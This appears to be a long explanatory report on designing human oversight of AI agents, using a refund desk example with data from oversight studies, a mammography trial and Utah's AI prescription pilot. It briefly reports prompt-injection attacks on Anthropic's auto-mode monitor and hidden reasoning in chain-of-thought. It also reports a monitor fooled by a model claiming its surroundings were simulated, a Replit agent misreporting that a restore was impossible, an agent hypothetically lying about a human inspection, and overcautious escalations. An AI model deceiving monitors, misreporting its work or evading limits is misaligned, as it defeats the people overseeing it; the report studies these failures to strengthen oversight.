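Bainbridge described how an automatic controller in an industrial plant can compensate for a failing part and so hide the problem until it is beyond control. A refund agent that finds another source whenever the order database fails would score well for robustness, but the shop should still record each failure and alert someone.

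The argument doesn't establish how much workflow matters compared with the model. But changing only what people see can make a large difference, as it did with Hossain and colleagues' approval prompts.

### Whether better models and automated checks will be enough

The strongest objection is that people are the weak part of the arrangement, so companies should improve the models and let software do the checking. Newer models break fewer rules in tests, and Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, caught far more dangerous commands than its 1,053 paid testers did. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack auto mode, which missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another evaluation Anthropic commissioned, all 720 attempts to hijack three of its models with planted instructions failed while auto mode was on.

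These results make a good case against asking people to approve every routine step, but a weaker one against workflow design, because auto mode is itself a redesigned workflow. Its classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to making the decisions. Anthropic also improved the check mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

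An automated check can also miss problems that matter to the shop, such as a small, permitted refund for goods the customer never returned. To catch such refunds, the shop has to decide what counts as a return and connect the check to the warehouse's records.

If models and checks become good enough, people's vigilance and skill may hardly matter for some tasks. Few people worry that elevator passengers can't operate the machinery by hand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* replies that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, but that reply gets weaker as models improve. The paper's other reply, which holds up better, is that an agent serving different people will face conflicting needs, such as when a shop wants to save money and a customer wants a refund. A more capable agent may find better compromises, but someone still has to decide how much each side's interests count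 and answer for that decision.

### Whether to rule out full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that some agents should not exist, however good the workflow. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed products and research and considered how growing autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks grow as people give up control, and found no clear benefit in giving it up completely. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

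This position rules out less than the title suggests. A refund agent that settles every claim alone, using only the functions the shop has given it, is not fully autonomous, but one that could write code to remove its own spending limit would be. The case against building an agent that could do this is persuasive, because every other safeguard at the shop also depends on the agent being unable to remove it. Supporters of full autonomy hope that very capable systems could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that even these systems should remain under some human control.

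Their broader claim, that risk rises with autonomy, has weaker support because it rests on reasoning about each value rather than on measured harm. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so replacing their approval with an automated check would have given the agent more autonomy and reduced the danger.

Keeping a person involved also doesn't guarantee control, as Mitchell and Ghosh argue in their 2025 paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. People need other information to check a system against. In the paper's example, US computers falsely indicated in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the false alarm by comparing different warning systems. An officer who could see only the faulty system would have been much less likely to catch the error.

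## Deciding which work goes to the AI and how much of it people review

An oversight policy sets which cases or steps an AI handles alone and which go to a person. A shop, for example, could have an employee approve every refund, let an AI agent settle them all, or choose something in between. It could give the agent some kinds of claim and keep others for staff, or have staff review only the claims on which the agent has low confidence. To choose a policy, the shop needs to know how much a mistake would cost on each kind of claim and how much a reviewer would improve the result.

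### Which features of a task matter

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task to consider before delegating it. Three of them matter most at a refund desk. Criticality is how serious a failure would be. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a formal proof, so it hardly matters who wrote it, but open-ended research is harder to check and needs a trusted worker or expensive supervision. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. For example, a worker can delete a draft email but can't take it back after a customer has read it.

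| | Late parcel, $15 refund | Torn jacket, $90 refund | Closing an account for suspected fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Low | Moderate | High, since the shop may lose an honest customer |
| Checking the result | Easy, from the courier's record | Takes a look at the photographs | Hard, because no single record settles it |
| Undoing an error | Easy | Usually possible | Only partly, since the customer may not return |
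| Sensible division | The agent decides, and staff audit a sample | The agent drafts, and an employee checks the photographs | The agent gathers evidence, and an employee decides |

The three features fit the earlier rule that a check is worth making if p × d × L > c. Costly or irreversible errors raise the loss L, while easy verification raises the detection rate d and lowers the checking cost c. If the agent gets 1% of late-parcel claims wrong, checking one saves at most 15 cents on average. If it gets 10% of jacket claims wrong and an employee catches 80% of those errors, a check saves an average of $7.20.

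The fraud case is different because L is large but d may be small. An employee who reads the agent's argument for closing an account would have to repeat most of the investigation to find a mistake in it. When a high-stakes result is this hard to check, it is probably better to have a person make the decision in the first place than to have one review it. Tomašev and colleagues add that monitoring an AI closely enough on a high-consequence task may cost more than giving the task to a person.

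A shop can also change these features. If it suspends a suspicious account for a week instead of closing it, a mistake is easier to undo, and the customer has time to object.

A single refund claim often involves several pieces of work that should be assigned differently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* proposes splitting a task wherever the output or the test for accepting it changes. A piece of work suits a language model better if its criteria are already fixed and someone can check the result by tracing it to a source or recalculating it. Running an approved credit-loss calculation meets these conditions, but deciding whether to adjust the result because managers dispute the economic forecast does not, because it requires choosing between defensible assumptions. At the refund desk, the AI agent could check when the jacket arrived and whether the claim is in time, while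 an employee decides whether the tear is a defect or ordinary wear.

The paper calls its allocations untested hypotheses. The shop also can't work out from this kind of reasoning how many jacket claims an employee needs to see. It needs data on its own agent for that.

### Finding the cheapest policy that is reliable enough

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a method for choosing an oversight policy from such data in *READY or Not*. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers. The method, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), has four steps.

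The shop first defines success. The definition can cover how the agent reached its decision as well as the decision itself, for example "the right amount, and the agent opened the photographs". Next, the shop runs the agent on cases with known answers and records each result, the agent's stated confidence and the cost. It then picks the cheapest policy that meets its reliability target. Finally, it freezes that policy and tests it on cases it has not used before.

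The third step is an optimisation problem:

Minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

Here π is an oversight policy, C(π) is its average cost per case, R(π) is the share of cases that end in success after any human review, and Y is the target for that share. The shop chooses the policy with the lowest average cost among those that meet the target.

In the simplest kind of policy, the agent finishes every case and states its confidence. Results at or above a threshold stand, and the rest go to a reviewer. Reliability and cost are then:

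R = s × a + (1 − s) × h

C = cost of running the agent + (1 − s) × cost of a review

The agent settles a share s of cases alone, with accuracy a on those cases, and a share h of the reviewed cases ends up right. If every review costs the same, the cheapest policy sends people the fewest cases.

Take an agent that gets 80% of 1,000 old claims right, with employees who get 90% of reviewed claims right. The figures are invented.

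| Send to an employee if confidence is below | Claims reviewed | Agent's accuracy on the rest | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 80% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 150 | 86% | 86.6% |
| 85% | 300 | 90% | 90.0% |
| 95% | 500 | 93% | 91.5% |

A shop with a target of 90% would choose the 85% threshold. The 95% threshold also meets the target, but it takes 200 more reviews.

The fourth step is necessary because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases probably does so partly by luck. Chatrath and colleagues therefore aim five percentage points above the target when they choose a threshold, then require the lower 95% confidence bound on the unseen cases to reach the target. In their tests, 95% of policies passed with the extra margin and only 46% without it. If the shop adjusts its threshold after looking at the final test, it needs fresh cases to test the new one.

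### Why two equally accurate models needed different amounts of review

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. In an audit, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For that question, it has to find the patient's normal creatinine level, the time of the scan and the later blood tests, and rule out long-term dialysis. It answers yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous, and gives its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half the cases to choose thresholds and the other half to test them, with a target of 76%.

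| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on cases it settled alone | 78% | 84% |
| Combined accuracy, if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The fourth row is calculated from the published figures. Sonnet 5 settled more cases alone and got more of them right because its confidence better separated its successes from its failures. If reviewers had received cases at random, they would have needed to take nearly half from either model. Choosing cases by GPT-5.4's confidence reduced that share somewhat, and choosing them by Sonnet 5's reduced it much more.

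Across the 16 systems, accuracy and discrimination were almost uncorrelated, so a business can't infer one from the other. Systems also have to report confidence in fine enough steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values in the whole study, and the only policy that met its target sent every case to a person.

The ten-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is less certain than the general finding. Both policies overshot the target, as the last row of the table shows, because each model's confidence scores allow only certain thresholds. This limit can also make a model with better discrimination need more review. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best discrimination of all 16 systems but needed 61.9% review, while MiniMax-M3, with the same accuracy and worse discrimination, needed 33.9%. When Chatrath and colleagues also counted serious errors in how the agent had investigated a case,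 the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 narrowed to 5.3 points (46.9% against 41.6%).

The type of verdict is also a useful signal, alongside confidence. Across all the systems, "yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time and "medically ambiguous" verdicts only 34%, yet average confidence fell only from 89% to 80%. Chatrath and colleagues tested a second policy that sent every "not enough data" and "ambiguous" verdict to a reviewer, along with other low-confidence answers. It needed slightly less review on average than the first (48.9% of cases compared with 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. For the refund desk, this suggests using both the type of claim and the agent's confidence, for instance by reviewing all fraud cases but only those late-parcel claims where the agent's confidence is low.

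### What happens when reviewers make mistakes

No clinician reviewed any of these audits. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of the cases they received, and they say their results depend on this. Less accurate reviewers would have to review more cases, because each review adds less to the total. If reviewers were right 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 would need review on 68.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 41.6%, and nine of the 16 systems would have to send every case to a person.

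The assumption looks optimistic for reviewers who start from the agent's answer, as people who check an AI's work often miss more than half of its errors. If they never overturn a correct answer, their accuracy is:

h = q + (1 − q) × d

where q is the agent's accuracy on the reviewed cases and d is the share of its errors that reviewers catch. In the invented example, the agent was already right on 170 of the 300 claims it sent for review. To get 270 of them right, as the table assumes, the employee has to correct 100 of the other 130, or 77%. An employee who catches 40% corrects only 52, and combined accuracy is then 85.2% instead of 90%. The shop can't make up the difference with more reviewing. Even if this employee checked all 1,000 claims, they would correct 80 of the agent's 200 errors, for an accuracy of 88%.

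The same calculation, applied roughly to the audits, implies that reviewers would have to correct about 72% of GPT-5.4's errors and 82% of Sonnet 5's to be right on 90% of the cases they received. The figure is higher for Sonnet 5 because a model that is better at identifying its own failures sends reviewers harder cases. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' accuracy may therefore vary with the policy, but their study holds it constant.

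They also calculate that reviewers must be at least 80.5% accurate for GPT-5.4's policy to pass and 67.7% accurate for Sonnet 5's. If reviewers caught only 40% of errors, they would be right on roughly 79% and 67% of the cases they received, so both policies would probably fall just short. Sonnet 5 therefore has an advantage only if the reviewers can handle difficult cases. A shop can plant errors to measure the detection rate instead of assuming one.

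The study covers only review at the end of a task. That suits an audit, in which the agent writes a report and changes nothing. It works less well for an agent that acts along the way, since Wang and colleagues found that the original error in a failed run usually comes early. The agent may make a payment or delete a file long before it gives its final answer. Chatrath and colleagues' framework allows for earlier intervention, but testing it takes more work. When a person steps in partway, everything afterwards may change, so the shop has to run the agent again under each policy instead of reusing saved results.

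The study also counts every wrong verdict equally. A refund desk that did this would treat a $2,000 mistake like a $15 one. READY lets the user add a limit on severe losses, and a shop with a few very large claims should probably set one.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. The Swedish screening trial mentioned earlier randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system helped decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

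In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a procedure in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologist saw only after a first look without the marks. The system flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to call these women back unless the alarm was obviously false. A radiologist always made the final decision, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. If the AI failed to produce a score, the examination went through the standard procedure.

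Lång and colleagues' interim analysis shows how well the scores separated the women, with about 40,000 in the AI group at that point.

| AI risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The second radiologist's time thus went to the 7% of examinations that contained 85% of the cancers found. But the table can't show which cancers the radiologists missed, and a low score might have made a single reader less careful. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of cancers doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one.

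The results for the whole trial are in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
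| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the new workflow found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no increase in false alarms. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, just inside the 20% increase the researchers had set in advance as the most they would accept. The new workflow is therefore very unlikely to miss many more of these cancers, but the trial doesn't show that it misses fewer.

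The researchers showed radiologists the risk scores to make use of the bias that scores create. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on cases marked low-risk and miss fewer cancers on cases marked high-risk. This differs from hiding the AI's assessment until people have made their own. Showing the scores seems to have worked here, but Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on the AI too much once they regard it as safe.

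The trial tested the scores, the marks and the second reader together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from each. It took place at one centre with one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Some of the extra cancers found were at an early stage and might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three main analyses measured such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

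The Swedish workflow never lets the AI close a case alone, unlike the policy in the clinical audits, so radiologists also read the low-scoring examinations. At 50 readings an hour, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours on these examinations for each cancer found. If nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists would have done about two-thirds fewer readings and missed six of the 244 cancers they found. The scores alone don't determine whether finding those six cancers justifies the time. People also contribute information that an image does not contain. About a quarter of the women whom a single radiologist called back had reported a symptom such as a lump.

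The audit policy sorted cases by the agent's confidence in its own answer, whereas the Swedish trial sorted them by the estimated risk of cancer. A shop may similarly want a person to review a $2,000 claim even if the agent is certain that it is valid.

Other screening programmes have combined radiologists and AI in different ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. The remaining radiologist and the AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each examination, AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%. The review averages the results of these two studies and the Swedish one but advises against using the average, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

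### Whether people and AI do better together

The Swedish result does not show that combining people and AI generally helps. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, but statistically significant.

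This is consistent with the Swedish trial, which compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it and had no group whose mammograms were read by the AI alone. People using AI can do better than people without it and still do worse than the AI alone. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Access to a more accurate model barely improved the physicians' scores, at least on cases where someone had already gathered the facts.

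MIT Sloan's summary of the meta-analysis reports that combinations did best on tasks where people outperform the AI alone, and on creating content. The first finding makes sense because reviewers can overturn correct answers as well as fix wrong ones. If an agent decides 900 of 1,000 claims correctly and an employee corrects 40% of its 100 errors, the review adds 40 correct decisions. But if the employee also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, it loses 45. A 5% rate isn't especially high, since participants in Hossain and colleagues' study of approval prompts rejected 8% to 14% of safe requests.

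Reviewing every claim becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves. If the agent were 98% accurate, the same employee would correct eight errors and introduce 49. Reviewing only the claims where the agent is weak avoids most of these new errors. On the 300 low-confidence claims in the earlier example, the employee would correct 52 errors and introduce about nine. Selective review can therefore improve accuracy as well as save time, and the case for it gets stronger as models improve.

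Most of Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments predate the language models that companies now use as agents, and there is less evidence on newer systems. A 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, found possible benefits that depended on the task and substantial uncertainty about most outcomes. This finding gives a company little reason to assume that its own combination of people and AI works.

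The shop can test this by comparing the agent alone, an employee alone and the two together on a few hundred old claims with known answers. If the employee's review lowers accuracy on late-parcel claims, the shop may still want a person to sign off on them for accountability, but it shouldn't also count the signature as a safeguard against errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* treats accountability as separate from whether a human check improves the judgement, which it leaves to experiments.

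## Limits on authority, records and named owners

An employee who approves an agent's actions may catch few of its errors, and probably fewer at the end of a long shift. Other protections don't depend on anyone paying attention at the time. If the payment system rejects refunds above $50, it will reject the two-hundredth such request of the day just as it rejected the first. People still have to choose, test and update these protections, but they can do that when they have time to think.

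### Permissions the agent cannot override

A shop can tell its agent never to refund more than $50, or it can have the payment system refuse larger refunds. The instruction works only if the agent follows it, while the payment system's limit holds even if the agent misreads its instructions or believes a customer who claims to be the manager. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. Each written rule is then enforced by a permission or a check that the agent cannot waive.

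The refund agent's account might let it read orders but not edit them, send refunds only to the card the customer used, and open only that customer's record. The limit on records does the most for safety, because nobody can take back a leaked address. Permissions also help staff decide how far to trust the agent, since they know there are some things it can't do, no matter how often it is wrong. They help accountability because whoever granted the access can be asked to justify it. Permissions help reliability least, and an agent that can't open a record it needs will fail or escalate more often.

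Permissions are often too broad. Amazon blamed its disputed outage on a role with the wrong access, and an agent that runs under an employee's login can do everything that employee can. Passing work between agents adds another risk. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which some chains of agents broke authorisation rules more often as they got longer, even when they completed more tasks. A manager who looked only at completed tasks would think those longer chains were better.

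A permission also doesn't ensure that an allowed action makes sense. The payment system will accept a $40 refund for a jacket that nobody sent back.

### Caps on the running total

An agent that handles 2,000 claims a week with a limit of $50 per claim could still pay out $100,000 a week. If it normally pays about $2,000 a day, the shop could cap the daily total at $3,000 and have the agent stop and alert a manager when it reaches the cap. A fault that makes the agent pay every claim in full would then cost at most $3,000 before the agent stopped and alerted the manager.

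A smaller fault that adds $500 a day could go on for much longer, because the total never reaches the cap. The weekly audit in an earlier example took two and a half weeks on average to find a fault, and by then this one would have cost about $8,750. The shop therefore needs both the cap and the audit.

Caps also work for things other than spending. The US retailer's AI emailed more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. A cap of 500 emails an hour would have kept that number below 3,000.

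A cap limits only what it measures. Five agents with a $3,000 cap each can spend $15,000 between them. A spending cap will never stop an agent that wrongly refuses every claim, because that agent spends nothing. The shop would need a separate alarm for a sudden rise in refusals. Caps can also make the service less reliable, since valid claims may exceed $3,000 by noon after Christmas. A manager who raises the cap for the holidays may forget to lower it.

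An expiry date solves that last problem. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent a digital credential that ties its permissions, budget and time limit to a responsible person. The credential is meant to prevent threats such as an agent that overspends its budget or keeps working after its authority has run out. A shop can apply the basic idea without the cryptography by setting the higher cap to lapse on 5 January and recording who approved it.

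### Steps that someone can undo

Whether a shop can undo a mistake depends on how quickly someone notices it. Suppose the shop holds each refund for 24 hours before the money leaves, but an auditor reads the past week's claims every Monday. Only about a seventh of the wrong refunds will still be on hold when the auditor sees them. A seven-day hold would let the shop cancel all of them, but every honest customer would wait a week for their money. The shop could hold only large refunds that long, or audit daily.

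Teams also need to practice recovery. Lemkin restored his database after Replit's agent had told him it was impossible, and a team that had rehearsed a restoration would have known the agent was wrong. DeBardeleben recommends testing whether a company can still reverse an approved but mistaken change under stress, and keeping the means of stopping an agent outside the agent's control. Backups should also be outside its control, because if the agent's account can delete them, one bad command could destroy both the data and its backup.

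Reversible steps mainly improve safety, but they also give accountability some practical value, because a manager who admits a mistake can correct it. Their effect on trust is less clear. When mistakes are easy to undo, staff have good reason to check less, but if the restoration then fails, they don't have the protection they relied on. Some steps cannot be undone, such as sending an email the customer has read or giving a pill the patient has swallowed.

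### Separating the proposer, the approver and the auditor

DeBardeleben calls dividing these jobs engineered heterogeneity. The main example is an agent that repairs failed physics simulations. One component proposes a change, and a critic examines it along with the diagnostic evidence. A policy gate holds sensitive changes for further approval. Another component carries out the change in a restricted area, and an auditor later studies the whole record. The division might look like this at a refund desk:

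| Role | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The agent drafts a refund and gives its reasons | Pay anyone |
| Critic | A second model or an employee compares the draft with the photographs and the courier's record | See only the agent's summary |
| Gate | The payment software applies the limits and holds large claims for a manager | Make an exception because the agent asks |
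| Executor | A simple program pays the approved amount | Change the amount or the recipient |
| Auditor | Someone outside the department reads a sample of cases and looks for trends | Earn a bonus for closing claims quickly |

The auditor can find problems that aren't visible in any single decision. DeBardeleben warns that an agent's authority can grow a little at a time while the records of its work become less detailed. The shop might raise the refund limit from $50 to $75 and then to $100, and in between remove the photographs from the approval screen to save space. Each change seems reasonable on its own.

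The roles are only as independent as the information they use. If the warehouse software wrongly marks an item as returned and all five roles rely on that record, they will all approve the refund. DeBardeleben accepts that a shared tool or a misleading context can compromise several components at once. Giving the critic the courier's tracking record would help here, because the critic could check the return against a separate source. Rotating models between roles may make their blind spots less predictable, but they would all still rely on the same false record.

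Separating the critic from the gate can also weaken accountability. When a wrong refund gets through, the critic and the gate's designer can blame each other, so someone still has to answer for the whole process.

### An owner who can suspend the agent

The named owner of an agent needs the power to switch it off without asking permission, enough information to know when to do so, and a deputy for nights and holidays. An owner who gets only a monthly report could learn about a fault four weeks late.

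The owner may well hesitate to suspend an agent if doing so leaves 300 customers waiting and nobody can settle claims by hand. The shop can make the decision easier by agreeing on a threshold in advance, such as suspending the agent if more than 2% of audited refunds are wrong. The owner then doesn't have to defend the decision on a busy afternoon with incomplete evidence.

Ramil and colleagues worry about owners who deny responsibility for what their agents did. Their credential would prove who had delegated the work, which would help when agents from several companies deal with one another and a customer can't tell whose agent made a mistake. But it wouldn't prove that the person had the time or knowledge to supervise the work. If a shop names a junior employee as owner but gives them no power to change the agent's limits, the credential would make it easier to blame the wrong person.

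### What a log has to contain

An owner can explain a decision only if someone can reconstruct it. For the wrongly refused kettle, the shop would need at least the following.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The customer's message, photographs and order record as they were at the time | The order may have changed since |
| The versions of the model, instructions, refund policy and tools | Nobody can repeat the case without them |
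| The permission the agent used and who granted it | It connects the action to a person |
| Each action as the payment system recorded it | The agent may describe its actions wrongly |
| What the approval screen showed, and for how long | The employee may never have seen the photograph |
| Any later complaint, appeal or reversal | The shop learns which decisions were wrong |

Pan and colleagues give an example of why versions matter. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No part of the system seems to have failed. If the log leaves out which version the assistant retrieved, the technician looks careless.

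The agent must not be able to edit the log. The shop also has to protect the log, since it will contain customers' addresses and photographs. Somebody has to read it too, because a complete record of a fault is of little use if nobody looks at it until a customer sues.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but a record of this text may not explain the decision. Pan and colleagues warn that the text may not match the process that produced the answer, even when the answer is right. Training can make the mismatch worse, because if developers penalise a model for writing about shortcuts, it may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still taking them. A reader who trusts the text can also be misled, as Anthropic's monitor was when it accepted Mythos 5's claims that its surroundings were simulated.

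The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping because it often shows where to look, but it is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. To find out whether the agent opened the photographs, a shop should check the file access records, not the agent's claim to have "reviewed all the evidence".

### Reviewing incidents

Engineers in older industries have a routine for learning from failures: report each one, find its cause, correct it and check that the correction worked. Pan and colleagues adapt this routine to AI by sorting causes into four levels. The kettle refusal could have causes at all four:

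- **Component:** the model mistook a crack for a reflection.
- **Working loop:** the agent didn't ask for a second photograph or escalate the claim.
- **Conduct:** it told the customer that a person had inspected the kettle, which was untrue.
- **Organisation:** the department rewarded employees for closing claims quickly.

A review that stopped at the first level would lead to a better image model but leave the bonus in place. DeBardeleben similarly argues that reviewers should treat the model as one part of a deployment and ask what the deployment allowed it to do.

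Incident records also need to show how many cases the system handled. Suppose the shop recorded four wrong refusals in May and six in June. If it handled 1,000 claims in May and 3,000 in June, the rate of wrong refusals fell from 0.4% to 0.2%. Pan and colleagues criticise public reports of AI failures for rarely including how much the system was used.

Incident review contributes to all four requirements, but only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. Review alone can't find errors that nobody notices, so it should cover audit findings and near misses as well as complaints. Staff also have to be willing to report their own mistakes, and they may not be if the last review ended with a dismissal. Each correction changes the system, so the shop has to retest whatever the correction affects.

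### Widening authority in stages

Staged autonomy means giving an agent a little authority, measuring how it performs, and giving it more only if it does well enough. For example, a shop could let an agent pay refunds of up to $20, audit 500 of them, and raise the limit to $50 if fewer than 1% are wrong. For this to work, the shop has to set the pass mark before it sees the results, and move the agent back a stage when the results get worse or a new model replaces the old one.

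Small stages can easily miss rare harms. If one decision in 1,000 is disastrous, a stage of 250 decisions has only a 22% chance of including one (1 − 0.999^250), and a stage of 1,250 has a 71% chance. A clean record at an early stage is therefore a good reason to try the next stage, but not to remove the caps and permissions.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing staged autonomy on a task where mistakes can injure people. In January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a telehealth company, use AI to renew prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the process. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health.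 It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The agreement contains most of the controls described above. The AI can renew only about 190 listed drugs, and it can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Doctronic has to keep its test systems separate from its live ones, log every decision point and report to the state each month. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a physician. The state can end the agreement at any time.

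Physicians review less as the pilot grows.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Fortune (2026) describes the first threshold differently, as 250 renewals in each category of medication, which would be a stricter test. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required scores. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves on. That leaves the state to decide whether the results are good enough after it has seen them.

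Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information about a case, a second one reviewed it. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

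Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have recommended renewing 720. The first physician would have questioned about 65 of these, and about 22 would have satisfied neither physician. At stage three, physicians reviewing a 10% sample would see about two of those 22, and the other patients, about 20, would already have their pills.

These figures probably make the AI look better than it is. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and a second physician looked only at cases the first had questioned, so this second review could only raise the agreement rate. Agreement also doesn't prove the AI was right, because a physician who sees its recommendation may accept a mistake they would not have made alone. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but planting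 a few unsafe renewals among the real ones would test the reviewers better. The state has started an independent evaluation.

The disagreements physicians recorded seem to have been mild. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the risk in the disputed cases "minor-to-moderate" or lower. Outside testers found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

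After seven months the pilot was still in stage one, in which a physician had to approve every renewal, so the published results can't show how the AI would perform without that approval. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the system had been too cautious and that the company could tune it to approve more requests. That may be sensible, but the company would then need to measure the agreement rates again, because the published rates would apply to the old system.

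Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. According to Fortune, the company says this holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. But Michelle Mello, a health-law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, points out that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic, and the state has since had the pilot's terms updated to clarify liability. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient gets paid, but only after it is established who was responsible for the patient's care and what they owed the patient.

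The pilot's critics object mainly to the order of events. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Bressman, another critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The main evidence at that point was a study by the company's scientists, which compared diagnoses in telehealth consultations and did not test renewals. The officials' answer is reasonable for stage one if the physicians catch the errors, but it will not work for stage three.

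Utah has changed its approach in newer pilots. August AI will also renew prescriptions, under terms that add a drug list ranked by risk, clearer liability rules and outside evaluation, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that August AI also needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Requiring approval is better than relying on a headcount, though its value depends on what the regulators ask to see.

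A third company, Nolla Health, began offering new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels in October. Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. The drugs carry little risk, and a physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. But HealthDay reports that every prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Unless that clinician can see and stop the prescriptions, the arrangement is close to the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

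### What law and official guidance require

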